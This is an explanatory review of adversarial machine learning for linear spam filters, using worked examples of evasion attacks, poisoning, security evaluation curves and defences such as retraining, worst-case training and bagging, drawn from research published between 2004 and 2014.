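# Trade-offs between accuracy and adversarial security when choosing a classifier

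## How linear classifiers work, how they are evaded and how both are measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Designers usually choose the most accurate candidate, the one that makes the fewest errors on examples with known answers. This works well where nobody gains from an error, but spammers, malware writers and people who hold fake fingerprints up to a scanner alter their inputs to cause errors. Designers who face such attacks have to weigh both accuracy without attack and security. Accuracy without attack is performance on test data that nobody has altered to fool the classifier. Security is the performance that remains under a stated attack, and it is always relative to that attack, since a filter that withstands one kind of tampering may fail under another.

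Research on the problem grew out of spam filtering. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of adversarial machine learning, dates the field's beginning to 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text of a spam email could fool a simple filter, and *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek) showed the same soon afterwards. Two decades later, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described an "inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy".

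Whether a designer faces that trade-off depends on the candidate classifiers. Several may be almost equally accurate but differ widely in security, so choosing the most secure one loses almost no accuracy. In other cases, the more secure candidate makes more errors on ordinary data, and someone has to decide how many extra errors to accept for the added security. A linear spam filter is simple enough to show both cases with calculations done by hand.

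### The linear score

The designer starts from a list of d words. Each email becomes a row of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, where x_i is 1 if the email contains word i and 0 if it does not. This representation is called a "bag of words" because it doesn't record word order or repetition. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* that classifiers of this kind are accurate and easy to interpret, and that real filters such as SpamAssassin and SpamBayes use them.

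A linear classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words present:

g(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Words typical of spam have positive weights, and words typical of legitimate mail have negative ones. The bias b sets the threshold. The filter blocks an email when g(x) is at least zero, which means the weighted sum of its words is at least −b.

Take two filters that use the same five words:

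Filter A: g(x) = 4x₁ + 0.25(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) − 2.5

Filter B: g(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 2.5

Word 1 might be the name of a drug that spammers sell and hardly anyone else mentions. Words 2 to 5 might be "free", "offer", "price" and "order", which are common in spam but also appear in ordinary business mail. A spam email containing all five words scores 2.5 on both filters, so both block it. A supplier's legitimate email containing words 2, 3 and 4 scores 0.75 − 2.5 = −1.75 on filter A, which lets it through, but 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 on filter B, which blocks it.

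B's mistake is a false positive, a legitimate email marked as spam. Spam that the filter blocks is a true positive, and spam that gets through is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate email that the filter blocks, and the true positive rate is the share of spam that it blocks. As Lowd and Meek explain, moving the threshold lowers one kind of error but raises the other. If B's threshold rises from 2.5 to 3.5, the supplier's email gets through, but so does every spam email that contains only three of the five words.

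### How training sets the weights

A learning algorithm finds the weights from labelled emails by minimizing a total penalty, called the loss. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, so the product y·g(x) is positive when the filter is right and negative when it is wrong. The size of the product measures how far the email lies from the threshold. Support vector machines and logistic regression, the two methods that designers of linear filters most often compare, both produce a score of the form w·x + b but use different losses.

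A support vector machine uses the hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − y·g(x))

An email costs nothing once it is on the right side by a margin of at least 1. Short of that, the cost rises in a straight line. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, set out the full training problem, which is to minimise

½ w·w + C(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_n)

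over n training emails. Each ξ_i, called a slack variable, is the amount by which email i falls short of the margin, and at the minimum it equals that email's hinge loss.

Logistic regression treats the score as a statement about odds. In the formula that Lowd and Meek give for it (under its other name, the maximum entropy filter), the probability that an email is spam, divided by the probability that it is legitimate, equals exp(g(x)). A score of 0 means even odds and a score of 2.5 means odds of about 12 to 1. Training looks for the weights that make the known labels most probable, which amounts to minimising the sum of the logistic loss:

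log(1 + exp(−y·g(x)))

The logistic loss shrinks as the score moves further to the correct side, but it never reaches zero. Every training email therefore affects the weights of a logistic regression at least slightly, whereas correctly classified emails well beyond the margin don't affect the weights of a support vector machine.

Across the two emails above, filter A has a lower total loss than filter B under both hinge loss and logistic loss. On the five-word spam, both filters have a hinge loss of 0 and a logistic loss of 0.08. On the supplier's email, B has a hinge loss of 1.5 and a logistic loss of 0.97, while A has a hinge loss of 0 and a logistic loss of 0.16. The more emails like the supplier's the training set contains, the more strongly training with either loss favours putting the weight on word 1.

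The term ½ w·w penalises large weights, which is called regularisation. It is usually meant to improve accuracy on new email, because a filter with unrestricted weights will fit chance patterns in the training data. The larger the constant C, the more the training errors count relative to the penalty. For filter A the penalty is ½(16 + 4 × 0.0625) = 8.125, and for B it is ½ × 5 = 2.5. If these were the only candidates and C were 1, training a support vector machine would select B unless the training data held at least four emails like the supplier's, because four hinge losses of 1.5 total 6, which exceeds the difference of 5.625 between the penalties. Logistic regression can use the same kind of penalty. Lowd and Meek express it as a prior belief that the weights lie close to zero, and in their tests on Hotmail email a tighter prior also raised the number of words that an attacker had to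 add.

Before any of this, the designer has to decide which words go on the list. A common method ranks words by information gain, which is the amount by which knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about the label:

IG(word) = H(label) − H(label given word)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit when spam and legitimate mail are equally likely. Suppose word 1 appears in 40 of 50 spam emails and in none of 50 legitimate ones. Its information gain is about 0.61 bits. A word that appears in 30 of the spam and 20 of the legitimate emails has a gain of about 0.03 bits. The designer keeps only the highest-ranked words. Zhang and colleagues cut a dictionary of more than 20,000 words to 500 in this way without a significant loss of accuracy.

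The ranking uses emails that arrived before anyone tried to get past the new filter. In the five-word example, keeping only the top-ranked word would leave the filter with word 1, so a spammer would never need to change more than one word.

### Getting past the filter

An evasion attack alters an input at test time so that a trained classifier mislabels it. A spammer can evade a bag-of-words filter in two ways. Bad-word obfuscation disguises a word with a positive weight, for example by writing "cheap" as "che4p". A human reader still understands it, but the feature for "cheap" switches from 1 to 0. Good-word insertion adds words with negative weights, the kind that appear in legitimate mail, and switches their features from 0 to 1. Spammers still use techniques similar to good-word insertion. In *Too salty to handle*, a follow-up to two of its 2025 reports, Cisco's security research group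 Talos describes widespread "hidden text salting" in malicious email, in which the sender uses the page-styling language CSS to insert irrelevant text into a message.

The attack budget is the maximum number of words, n_max, that a spammer can change in an email. It is limited because too many misspellings make a message unreadable, and then the spam fails even if it arrives. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) expresses the best attack within this budget as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the altered email x′ that minimises the sum of w_i x′_i while differing from the original in at most n_max words.

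For a linear filter, the attacker can find the solution without a search. Changing word i moves the score by exactly |w_i|, regardless of the other words, so the attacker goes through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest. The attacker obfuscates words that are present and have positive weights, and inserts words that are absent and have negative weights. Words already in the state that suits the attacker use none of the budget, and the attacker stops when the budget runs out.

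Applied to the spam with all five words, the procedure gives these scores:

| Words changed | Score on filter A | Score on filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

An attacker can get past filter A by removing word 1, but has to remove three words to get past filter B. Because A depends on the most reliable word, it classifies the supplier's email better than B does but is also easier to evade.

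B is more secure than A because no single word changes its score very much, and this has to be true of good words too. If both filters had a sixth word with a weight of −3, inserting that word would lower the spam's score to −0.5 on either filter, and B would be no more secure than A.

The limits on an attacker depend on the application. Zhang and colleagues also studied a detector of malicious PDF files that counts the keywords in each file. Adding keywords to a PDF is easy, but removing one is likely to corrupt the file, so the attacker can only increase the counts. A budget is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which changes are possible.

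Evasion leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas in a poisoning attack the attacker inserts or alters training data so that the classifier learns the wrong rule. A spammer might send messages full of everyday words, knowing that recipients will label them as spam. When the filter next retrains, it gives those words positive weights and starts blocking legitimate mail. A classifier that is secure against evasion may still be vulnerable to poisoning. B's advantage over A in the table, for example, assumes that the spammer cannot influence the training data.

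The table also assumes that the attacker knows both filters exactly, including the word list, every weight and the threshold. Biggio and colleagues call this perfect knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks with full knowledge of the system "white-box", those with little or none "black-box" and those in between "gray-box". An attacker with limited knowledge typically collects email similar to the filter's training data, trains a substitute filter on it and designs the attack against the substitute.

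Such an attacker does better to make as many changes as the budget allows. Suppose a spammer's substitute for filter B has the right weights but a threshold of 3.5. Removing two words lowers the spam's score on the substitute to −0.5, so it appears to get through, but the real filter still scores it 0.5 and blocks it. Removing three words, the full budget, gets it past the real filter. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend that designers simulate attackers who push the score as far as the budget allows, rather than ones who stop as soon as they cross the threshold.

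Designers assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter, even though few spammers ever see its weights. This assumption lets them measure the lowest performance to which an attacker with a given budget and set of permitted changes can drive the filter. A test against a less informed attacker gives a higher figure, but that figure holds only while the filter's details stay secret.

### Measuring accuracy and security

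The plain share of correct answers is a poor measure for a spam filter, because losing a legitimate email usually does more harm than receiving a spam. It also depends on one setting of the threshold. Researchers therefore often plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Biggio and colleagues use the part of the area under this curve where the filter blocks no more than 10% of legitimate mail:

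AUC10% = ∫ TP(FP) dFP, for FP from 0 to 0.1

A perfect filter scores 0.1, because it catches all spam across that whole range. A filter that blocks emails at random scores 0.005, because it blocks spam and legitimate mail at equal rates. Zhang and colleagues use a single point on the same curve, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

Limiting false positives also keeps comparisons of security fair. If filter B's threshold were lowered to 0.5, a spammer would have to remove all five words to evade it, but the filter would also block every legitimate email containing any of them.

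A security evaluation curve shows how a measure such as the AUC10% falls as the attack grows stronger. The designer fixes a budget, alters every spam in the test set as the attacker would, computes the AUC10% and repeats this with larger budgets. At a budget of zero, the curve gives the accuracy without attack. For a linear filter, one set of altered emails per budget is enough to compute the whole area, because the word-by-word procedure finds the lowest score whatever the threshold. Biggio and Roli illustrate these curves with two invented classifiers. A designer who expects attacks may well prefer the one that starts slightly lower, because its curve falls less steeply.

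Hardness of evasion condenses security into one number. It is the average smallest number of changes that gets a malicious input past the classifier. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with c(x′, x) for the number of words in which x′ and x differ, it is

the average, over all spam x, of the smallest c(x′, x) for which g(x′) < 0

For the five-word spam, the smallest number is 1 on filter A and 3 on filter B. For a spam with only words 1, 2 and 3, it is 1 on both. If those two emails made up the whole test set, A's hardness of evasion would be 1 and B's would be 2. A spam that gets through unaltered counts as 0, so a filter that misses a lot of ordinary spam scores low on this measure too.

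When the threshold is fixed and the attacker has perfect knowledge, the hardness of evasion is the sum of the points on the curve, which are the shares of spam still blocked at budgets of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Filter B blocks both emails at a budget of 0, one at budgets of 1 and 2, and none after that, so its hardness is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Because hardness is an average, it doesn't show the shape of the curve. A hardness of 3 may mean that every spam needs three changes, or that half need one and half need five. If a designer expects spammers to change a single word, the filter would still block all the spam in the first case but only half in the second.

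### Why cross-validation misses the difference

Cross-validation is the standard way to compare candidate classifiers. The designer splits the collected emails into, say, five parts, trains the filter on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. The average score across the five tests estimates how the filter will perform in use. This estimate relies on future emails coming from the same distribution as the collected ones, an assumption statisticians call stationarity.

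Suppose the designer runs this comparison on filters A and B, with their weights unchanged, using 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. If every spam email contains all five words and no legitimate email contains more than two of words 2 to 5, both filters classify everything correctly. Their cross-validation scores are tied, so a designer who picks at random has an even chance of choosing A, which can be evaded with a single change, even though B is more secure and equally accurate. If 20 of the legitimate emails instead contain words 2, 3 and 4, B blocks all 20 and its accuracy drops to 98%. B's extra security now comes with lower accuracy, but cross-validation measures only the accuracy, so a designer who relies on it will choose A.

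Collecting more email only makes the estimate of performance on unaltered email more precise. That estimate is the starting point of the security evaluation curve and gives no information about the curve's slope. Testing on the most recent email can reveal slow changes in what people write about, but it cannot show how spammers would respond to the filter, because they have no reason to adapt to it before it is in use. Word 1 looks reliable in the collected spam partly because spammers have not yet gained anything by leaving it out.

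The change in the data also depends on which filter the designer picks. Spammers have a reason to disguise word 1 if the filter is A, but have to disguise any three of the five words if it is B. Biggio and colleagues conclude that the designer has to simulate the attack. To simulate evasion, the designer leaves the training data and the legitimate test emails unchanged and replaces the test spam with versions altered to get past the filter being tested. Each filter needs its own set of altered spam. The five-word spam with word 1 removed gets past A, but B gives it 1.5 and blocks it. With words 2, 3 and 4 removed instead, it gets past B, but A gives it 1.75 and blocks it because it still contains word 1.

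## 2004 to 2010: the more accurate spam filter proves easier to evade

In 2004 the standard statistical spam filter was naive Bayes, a linear classifier that sets its weights by counting words. It worked well until spammers learned to disguise words typical of spam and insert words typical of legitimate email, and engineers had to keep rebuilding their filters by hand. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) proposed calculating the spammer's next move in advance and building the filter to counter it.

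### Spam filtering as a game

For each word it finds in an email, naive Bayes adds to the score

log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The two probabilities are the shares of spam and of legitimate training emails that contain the word. A word that appears in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail adds log 10, or about 2.3. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent. If "free" and "offer" nearly always appear together, the second word adds little new evidence, but naive Bayes counts both in full.

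Dalvi and colleagues modelled such a filter and a spammer as players in a game. In their experiments the filter gained 1 point for each correct decision, lost 1 for each missed spam, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate email it blocked. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam that got through and lost 1 for each word added, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile. The natural solution to a game like this is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. Finding one is generally intractable here, because the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of words. Dalvi and colleagues therefore analysed a single exchange, in which the designer trains naive Bayes on unaltered email, the spammer makes the best reply, and the designer adjusts the filter to that reply.

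The spammer's best reply is the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, as long as it costs less than getting through is worth. Since the designer can compute this reply too, the adjusted filter can reason backwards from the email it receives. If A(x) is the form in which the spammer sends an original spam x, the probability that a spam arrives as x′ is

P_A(x′ | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every x for which A(x) = x′

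Spammers would disguise much of the spam that would otherwise be blocked, so that it falls just below the threshold and contains several words strongly associated with legitimate email. An email like that therefore becomes more suspicious, and one that looks like undisguised spam becomes less suspicious.

One of the test collections, Ling-Spam, holds 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the penalty for blocking a legitimate email set at 10, naive Bayes missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. Once the spammer added words, naive Bayes missed all 481, while the adjusted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, naive Bayes missed 408 and the adjusted filter missed 164.

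Dalvi and colleagues tested the adjusted filter only on altered spam, so these figures don't include its accuracy without attack. A filter that treats undisguised spam as less suspicious might well let more of it through. The figures also rest on strong assumptions. The designer knows how much effort each change takes the spammer and has training data that nobody has tampered with. The spammer knows every detail of the original filter and always finds the disguise that takes the least effort, but doesn't know that the designer has adjusted the filter. This ignorance matters a great deal, because the adjusted filter looks for emails that carry just enough good words to pass the original one, and a spammer who knew this could add more.

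Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer learning a new model of the filter each time. The adjusted filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its score alternated between two values. The good words that the spammer added in one round became common in spam, so the next filter no longer counted them as good. The spammer then dropped them, and the filter after that counted them as good again.

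### Naive Bayes against logistic regression

Lowd and Meek tested the same attacks against a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter. They trained both on 500,000 emails from before 1 May 2004 that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, and tested them on 10,000 emails that other users received in the first eight days of May. The filters used just under 290,000 features, mostly words from the subject and body, and some properties of the message headers. Lowd and Meek set each threshold so that the filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. This rate is high, but it partly reflects mistakes in the users' labels, and the filters were easier to evade in a brief trial at 5%.

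At this setting, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. A designer who looked only at accuracy without attack would have had no reason to choose naive Bayes.

Logistic regression's weights made it potentially easier to evade than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek scaled each filter so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. On this scale, a word with a weight of −0.1 takes that spam a tenth of the way past the filter. The most negative weight was −0.63 in logistic regression and −0.13 in naive Bayes. A single word could therefore take the median blocked spam 63% of the way past logistic regression, whereas getting it past naive Bayes would require at least eight words. The average negative weights were almost the same, at −0.023 and −0.024 respectively. Logistic regression had a few exceptionally useful good words, so its weakness depended on whether a spammer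 could find them.

The difference probably comes from how the two methods treat overlapping evidence. Naive Bayes counts every word in full, so a typical spam message gets a large total score from many words that each contribute little. Logistic regression fits all the weights together and discounts words that repeat what others show. This makes it more accurate but leaves a typical spam message closer to the threshold, relative to the largest weights.

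Lowd and Meek then measured how many good words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. One of the two kinds of spammer they tested had no access to the filter and had to guess words from public text. Adding random dictionary words made an email look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Common English words worked, but the spammer usually had to add more than 1,000 of them. The best guesses were words that appear often in ordinary writing and rarely in a public archive of spam.

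A spammer with a test account can do better by sending messages and seeing which ones the filter blocks. The "First-N" attack starts with one legitimate message and one spam, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds dictionary words to this barely blocked message one at a time, and any word that gets it through is a good word. The "Best-N" attack also ranks the good words, by adding a spam-like word to the barely blocked message and checking which good words still get it through. Those words outweigh the spam-like one, and repeating the test with other spam-like words narrows the list to the strongest.

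| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, logistic regression | Queries, naive Bayes | Queries, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public word lists | 112 | 149 | 0 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 20 | 3,083 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 9 | 61,982 | 68,987 |

Which of the two filters is harder to evade depends on whether the spammer can query them. Without queries, logistic regression is both more accurate and somewhat harder to evade, so the designer faces no trade-off. When the spammer can send queries, evading logistic regression takes only about a third as many words as evading naive Bayes, and the designer has to weigh that against the 31% reduction in missed spam.

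The comparison using public word lists is the least certain of the three, because each filter's figure comes from the list that worked best against it. The 112 words against naive Bayes came from Reuters news articles, while 735 words from the same source were required against logistic regression. The 149 words against logistic regression came from messages on the discussion network Usenet, while 257 words from that source were required against naive Bayes. Lists drawn from general written and spoken English also worked better against naive Bayes. Choosing words by their frequency in ordinary text relative to spam is close to how naive Bayes computes its weights, which helps explain why a guessing spammer did comparatively well against it.

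Whether a spammer will bother sending test emails to a filter depends on how many accounts it protects. Lowd and Meek reckoned that sending 100,000 test emails would be reasonable to get 10 million spam emails past a filter. For a filter that protects 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 might be too many. A large webmail provider, where anyone can open an account, should therefore expect the attacks that favour naive Bayes, while a small organisation with a private filter may not have to.

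The gap appeared again when the spammer could obfuscate words as well as add them. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes an experiment on the same data in which the spammer tries to disguise a particular spam with as few changes as possible. The search starts from a legitimate message that the filter accepts. It then undoes differences between that message and the spam, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. Lowd and Meek proved that for a linear filter this never takes more than twice the minimum number of changes. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median was 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against logistic regression. The maximum was 723 against naive Bayes and 49 against logistic regression. These figures exclude runs in which the search could not start (16% for naive Bayes and 28% for logistic regression), so they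 somewhat overstate how easy logistic regression was to evade.

Lowd and Meek also tightened the prior on the weights of logistic regression, cutting its variance from 0.1 to 0.01, and each attack then needed 60% to 100% more words. For Best-N, that raises the number of words from 9 to between 14 and 18, still well below the 29 for naive Bayes. They expected an even tighter prior to make the filter more secure but less accurate when not under attack. The variance of 0.1 had performed best on unaltered validation email.

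### The case for accuracy and frequent retraining

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often, so that the words spammers overuse stop counting as evidence that a message is legitimate. They did not recommend returning to naive Bayes.

They tested this by splitting the 10,000 test emails in half. In the first half, they added good words to each spam message, chosen at random from a list of 1,000, until the message got through or had 100 extra words. They added these emails to the training data, duplicated them to give them more influence, and retrained the filters. On the second half, adding First-N words had made the original naive Bayes filter block 63% less spam and the original logistic regression filter block 99.8% less. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much attacked spam as they had blocked before any attack, with a shortfall of at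 most 0.15%.

Lowd and Meek gave no raw error rates because of the labelling mistakes, so this rough comparison assumes that naive Bayes misses 100 of every 1,000 unaltered spam emails. Logistic regression then misses 69, so it blocks 931 to naive Bayes's 900. Under the First-N attack, naive Bayes still blocks about 337 and logistic regression about 2. Logistic regression therefore blocks 31 more spam emails per 1,000 without the attack and about 335 fewer with it. It blocks more spam overall as long as less than about one spam email in twelve contains good words that the filter has not yet been retrained to discount. Retraining lowers that share, and if it does so fast enough, the more accurate filter is the better choice.

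A more general argument for reacting to attacks instead of anticipating them is that a designer who gives up accuracy for security loses that accuracy every day, while the attack may never come or may take a different form. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) showed in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that under certain conditions a defender who only responds to past attacks does almost as well as one who planned for them. In their model, an attacker moves between machines in a computer network along links. The defender divides a fixed budget B among the links, and the more a link receives, the more it costs to attack. After each attack the defender sees which links the attacker used, multiplies their shares of the budget by a factor greater than 1, and rescales all the shares to keep the total at B.

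Barth and colleagues compared this rule with the best fixed division of the budget, chosen with complete knowledge of the network and the attacker. After T attacks, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender is higher by at most

B √(log|E| / 2T) + B (log|E| + m) / T

where |E| is the number of links and m reflects how easy they are to defend. With 100 links and m equal to 1, the difference is at most about 5% of the budget after 1,000 attacks, and it keeps shrinking. The reactive defender can also do much better than a planner who guesses wrong. If an attacker wants only one of n equally exposed targets and the planner doesn't know which, the planner has to protect all n equally. The attacker's return is then n times what it would be against an informed defence.

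The result requires that no single attack be catastrophic, that the defender can move the budget without penalty, and that the defender sees the attacks. Spam filtering meets these conditions fairly well, because one missed spam message is usually just a nuisance, changing weights is easy, and users report spam. Malware detection meets them less well, because one malicious file may do lasting damage before anyone can learn from it.

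Barth and colleagues also warned against overreacting to the latest attack. They advised defenders to consider all past attacks, giving older ones less weight. In the repeated game of Dalvi and colleagues, for example, the spammer and filter ended up in a cycle because each new model learned only from the latest round and no longer accounted for the good words that spammers had used before.

The argument for retraining is strong for ordinary spam, but the evidence for it is weaker than the recovery in Lowd and Meek's test suggests. They chose the number of duplicates by performance on test data, which makes the result somewhat optimistic. They also did not report a second round, in which the spammer queries the retrained filter for new words. Instead, they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. Finding a list can be quick, since First-N found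 100 good words in under 1,000 queries in more than 60% of runs, and a spammer can send many queries at once. The filter needs labelled examples of the new spam before it can respond, and a spammer who knows that it learns from users' reports can try to poison it. The theorem of Barth and colleagues is about dividing a security budget and applies to classifiers only by analogy.

A designer can retrain either filter, and the more secure one lets less spam through until the update is ready. If two filters are almost equally accurate, frequent retraining is therefore no reason to pick the one that is easier to evade. Choosing the more accurate filter makes sense when the gain in accuracy is large, as it was on the Hotmail data, and the time between attack and update is short.

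### Training for the worst deletion

Other researchers tried to make the filter harder to evade from the start by keeping its weights from concentrating on a few words. The developers of the open-source filter SpamAssassin already did this by hand, adjusting the trained weights because they did not consider them reliable enough against spammers.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, built the precaution into training. They assumed that an adversary may delete up to K features from each email, and they trained a support vector machine to have the lowest loss after the most damaging deletions. Their method minimises

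½ w·w + C × the sum over all training emails of max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + s)

This is the ordinary training problem for a support vector machine with one extra term, s, for each email. An adversary who deletes K features does the most harm by removing the ones that contribute most to the correct decision, and s is the sum of their contributions. The adversary can't delete the bias.

Filters A and B from the five-word example show the effect. With ordinary hinge loss, A had a total loss of 0 on the five-word spam and the supplier's legitimate email, and B had a total loss of 1.5. Now let K be 1. On filter A, the worst deletion from the spam is word 1, which lowers the score from 2.5 to −1.5 and gives a loss of 2.5. On filter B, deleting any word from the spam leaves a score of 1.5 and a loss of 0. Deleting words from the supplier's email only makes it look more legitimate, so its worst-case loss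 is still 0 for A and 1.5 for B. The total loss is now 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B, which favours B.

Ignoring the penalty on large weights, B has the lower total only while the training set contains fewer than five emails like the supplier's for every three like the spam. Above that ratio, B's extra false positives outweigh its protection, and the more accurate A has the lower total. The parameter K sets this balance, because a larger K trains the classifier against more deletions.

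Since the most damaging deletions for a linear filter are easy to identify, the training problem remains a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. It is much larger than the ordinary training problem because it needs a variable for every combination of email and feature. Globerson and Roweis considered it practical for about a thousand emails and a thousand features.

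They compared their method with an ordinary linear support vector machine on SpamBase, a public collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, and on 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox. In each run they trained on only 50 emails, then deleted up to 50 features from each test email. On SpamBase their method made fewer errors at every level of deletion, even when no features were deleted. On the mailbox it did better up to about 20 deletions, after which both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

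Here the more secure classifier was also the more accurate one on unaltered email. Globerson and Roweis suggested that the ordinary support vector machine overfitted the few training examples, or that the email had changed over time. In either case, guarding against deleted words also helps keep the filter from relying on a word that happened to be informative in 50 training emails. The advantage may not carry over to a filter trained on 500,000 emails. The tests also made the designer's task easier than it would be in practice, because Globerson and Roweis chose K using separate emails with the same deletions as the test set, which tuned the method to the strength of the attack. Spammers also add words as well as delete them. A filter that still works after losing any one bad word may still give a good word a very large negative weight, which was the weakness Lowd and Meek had exploited.

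### Averaging filters to spread the weights

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, took a broader approach, proposing that training should avoid overemphasising the most informative features and underemphasising the less informative ones. This applied to both good and bad words, so that a spammer would have to change more of them. One of their methods, averaging, trains several linear classifiers on different random subsets of the features and takes the mean of their weights. When a subset leaves out the strongest words, the classifier trained on it gives larger weights to the weaker ones.

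Suppose that one classifier is filter A and that another, trained without word 1, gives words 2 to 5 a weight of 1 each, with the same bias of −2.5. Their average is

g(x) = 2x₁ + 0.625(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) − 2.5

The five-word spam scores 2 on this filter. With word 1 removed it scores 0, which is just enough to block it, so the spammer has to remove a second word. The supplier's email scores −0.625 and gets through. On these two emails the average is as accurate as A and harder to evade. It is also a single linear filter, so it runs as fast as A and needs extra computation only during training.

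Kolcz and Teo measured how evenly a filter spreads its weights by sorting them from the largest absolute value to the smallest and finding the share F(k) of the total that belongs to the k largest. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, condensed this into one number, the weight evenness:

E = 2/(d − 1) × [d − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(d))]

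E is 1 when all d weights have the same size and 0 when a single word has all the weight. For filter A, the five shares are 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. They sum to 4.5, so E is 2/4 × 0.5 = 0.25. E is 1 for filter B and 0.69 for the average above.

Biggio and colleagues noticed that averaging is nearly the same as the random subspace method, an established technique that improves accuracy by combining classifiers trained on random sets of features. They also tested bagging, a related technique that gives each classifier all the features but a random sample of the training emails, drawn with replacement. If a few emails make one word look very informative, some of the samples will not include them, and this may also even out the weights. If it did, designers would get more security from techniques they already used for accuracy.

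They trained logistic regression and support vector machines on 20,000 emails from TREC 2007, a public collection, with 20,000 words as features, and tested them on the next 20,000 emails. They combined 5, 10 or 20 classifiers, varied the size of the random subsets, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows results for the single classifiers and, for each technique, the setting with the most even weights.

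| Classifier | AUC10% without attack | Weight evenness |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single | 0.0994 | 0.309 |
| Logistic regression, bagging (20 classifiers, 50% of emails) | 0.0997 | 0.346 |
| Logistic regression, random subspaces (20 classifiers, 80% of words) | 0.0996 | 0.342 |
| Support vector machine, single | 0.0993 | 0.233 |
| Support vector machine, bagging (20 classifiers, 30% of emails) | 0.0997 | 0.274 |
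| Support vector machine, random subspaces (20 classifiers, 30% of words) | 0.0992 | 0.251 |

All of these filters come close to the maximum AUC10% of 0.1, so they are practically tied in accuracy. Under a worst-case attack, bagging improved the security of both kinds of classifier at every setting. Random subspaces slightly improved the security of logistic regression when they combined at least 10 classifiers. They never made the support vector machine more secure, even when they made its weights more uniform.

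Bagging thus gave the designer a little extra security without any loss of accuracy. A spammer who knew the weights could still bring the AUC10% down to 0.08 by changing fewer than 20 words, whether the target was a single logistic regression or a combination. Less informed spammers had to change more than 60. The average of linear filters is itself a linear filter, so any gain in security has to come from its weights. The popular argument that an attacker has to fool several classifiers instead of one therefore doesn't apply here.

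### Why even weights do not guarantee security

Biggio and colleagues found that filters with more even weights were also harder to evade, except for the support vector machine with random subspaces. If this held generally, designers could compare classifiers by their weights alone, without simulating attacks. Zhang and colleagues wanted such a shortcut for choosing features, so they tested the relationship on 200 linear classifiers, each trained on 200 distinct emails. They found almost no correlation between weight evenness and hardness of evasion, measured as the average minimum number of changes needed to get a spam email through.

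They suggested that weight evenness fails because it uses no information about the data beyond the weights. For example, if filter B's threshold rises from 2.5 to 4.5, its weights are still perfectly even, but the five-word spam now scores only 0.5 and gets through if one word is removed. The formula also ignores the sign of each weight and whether the spammer can exploit it. If a sixth word of weight −3 is added to both filters, A's evenness is 0.33 and B's is 0.75, but inserting that word gets the five-word spam past either one. Even where the weights determine security, the best way to distribute them depends on the attack, as *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) later showed for spam and PDF malware.

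The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. Biggio and colleagues compared versions of the same classifier, trained on the same large collection with the same words, so little besides the weights could vary. Zhang and colleagues trained each classifier on a different small sample, which could also change the threshold and the words that mattered. Weight evenness may therefore help a designer judge whether bagging has improved a particular filter, but it is a poor basis for choosing between filters that differ in other ways.

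## 2011 to 2014: choosing between support vector machines and logistic regression

A designer who cannot judge two filters by their weights has to attack both and compare the results. Researchers had run such tests since 2004, but each group devised its own procedure for one application, one kind of classifier and one attack, so designers with a different problem could not easily reuse it. In their 2014 journal paper, *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio and colleagues combined these procedures into a general method. Their first example was a choice between support vector machines and logistic regression for a spam filter.

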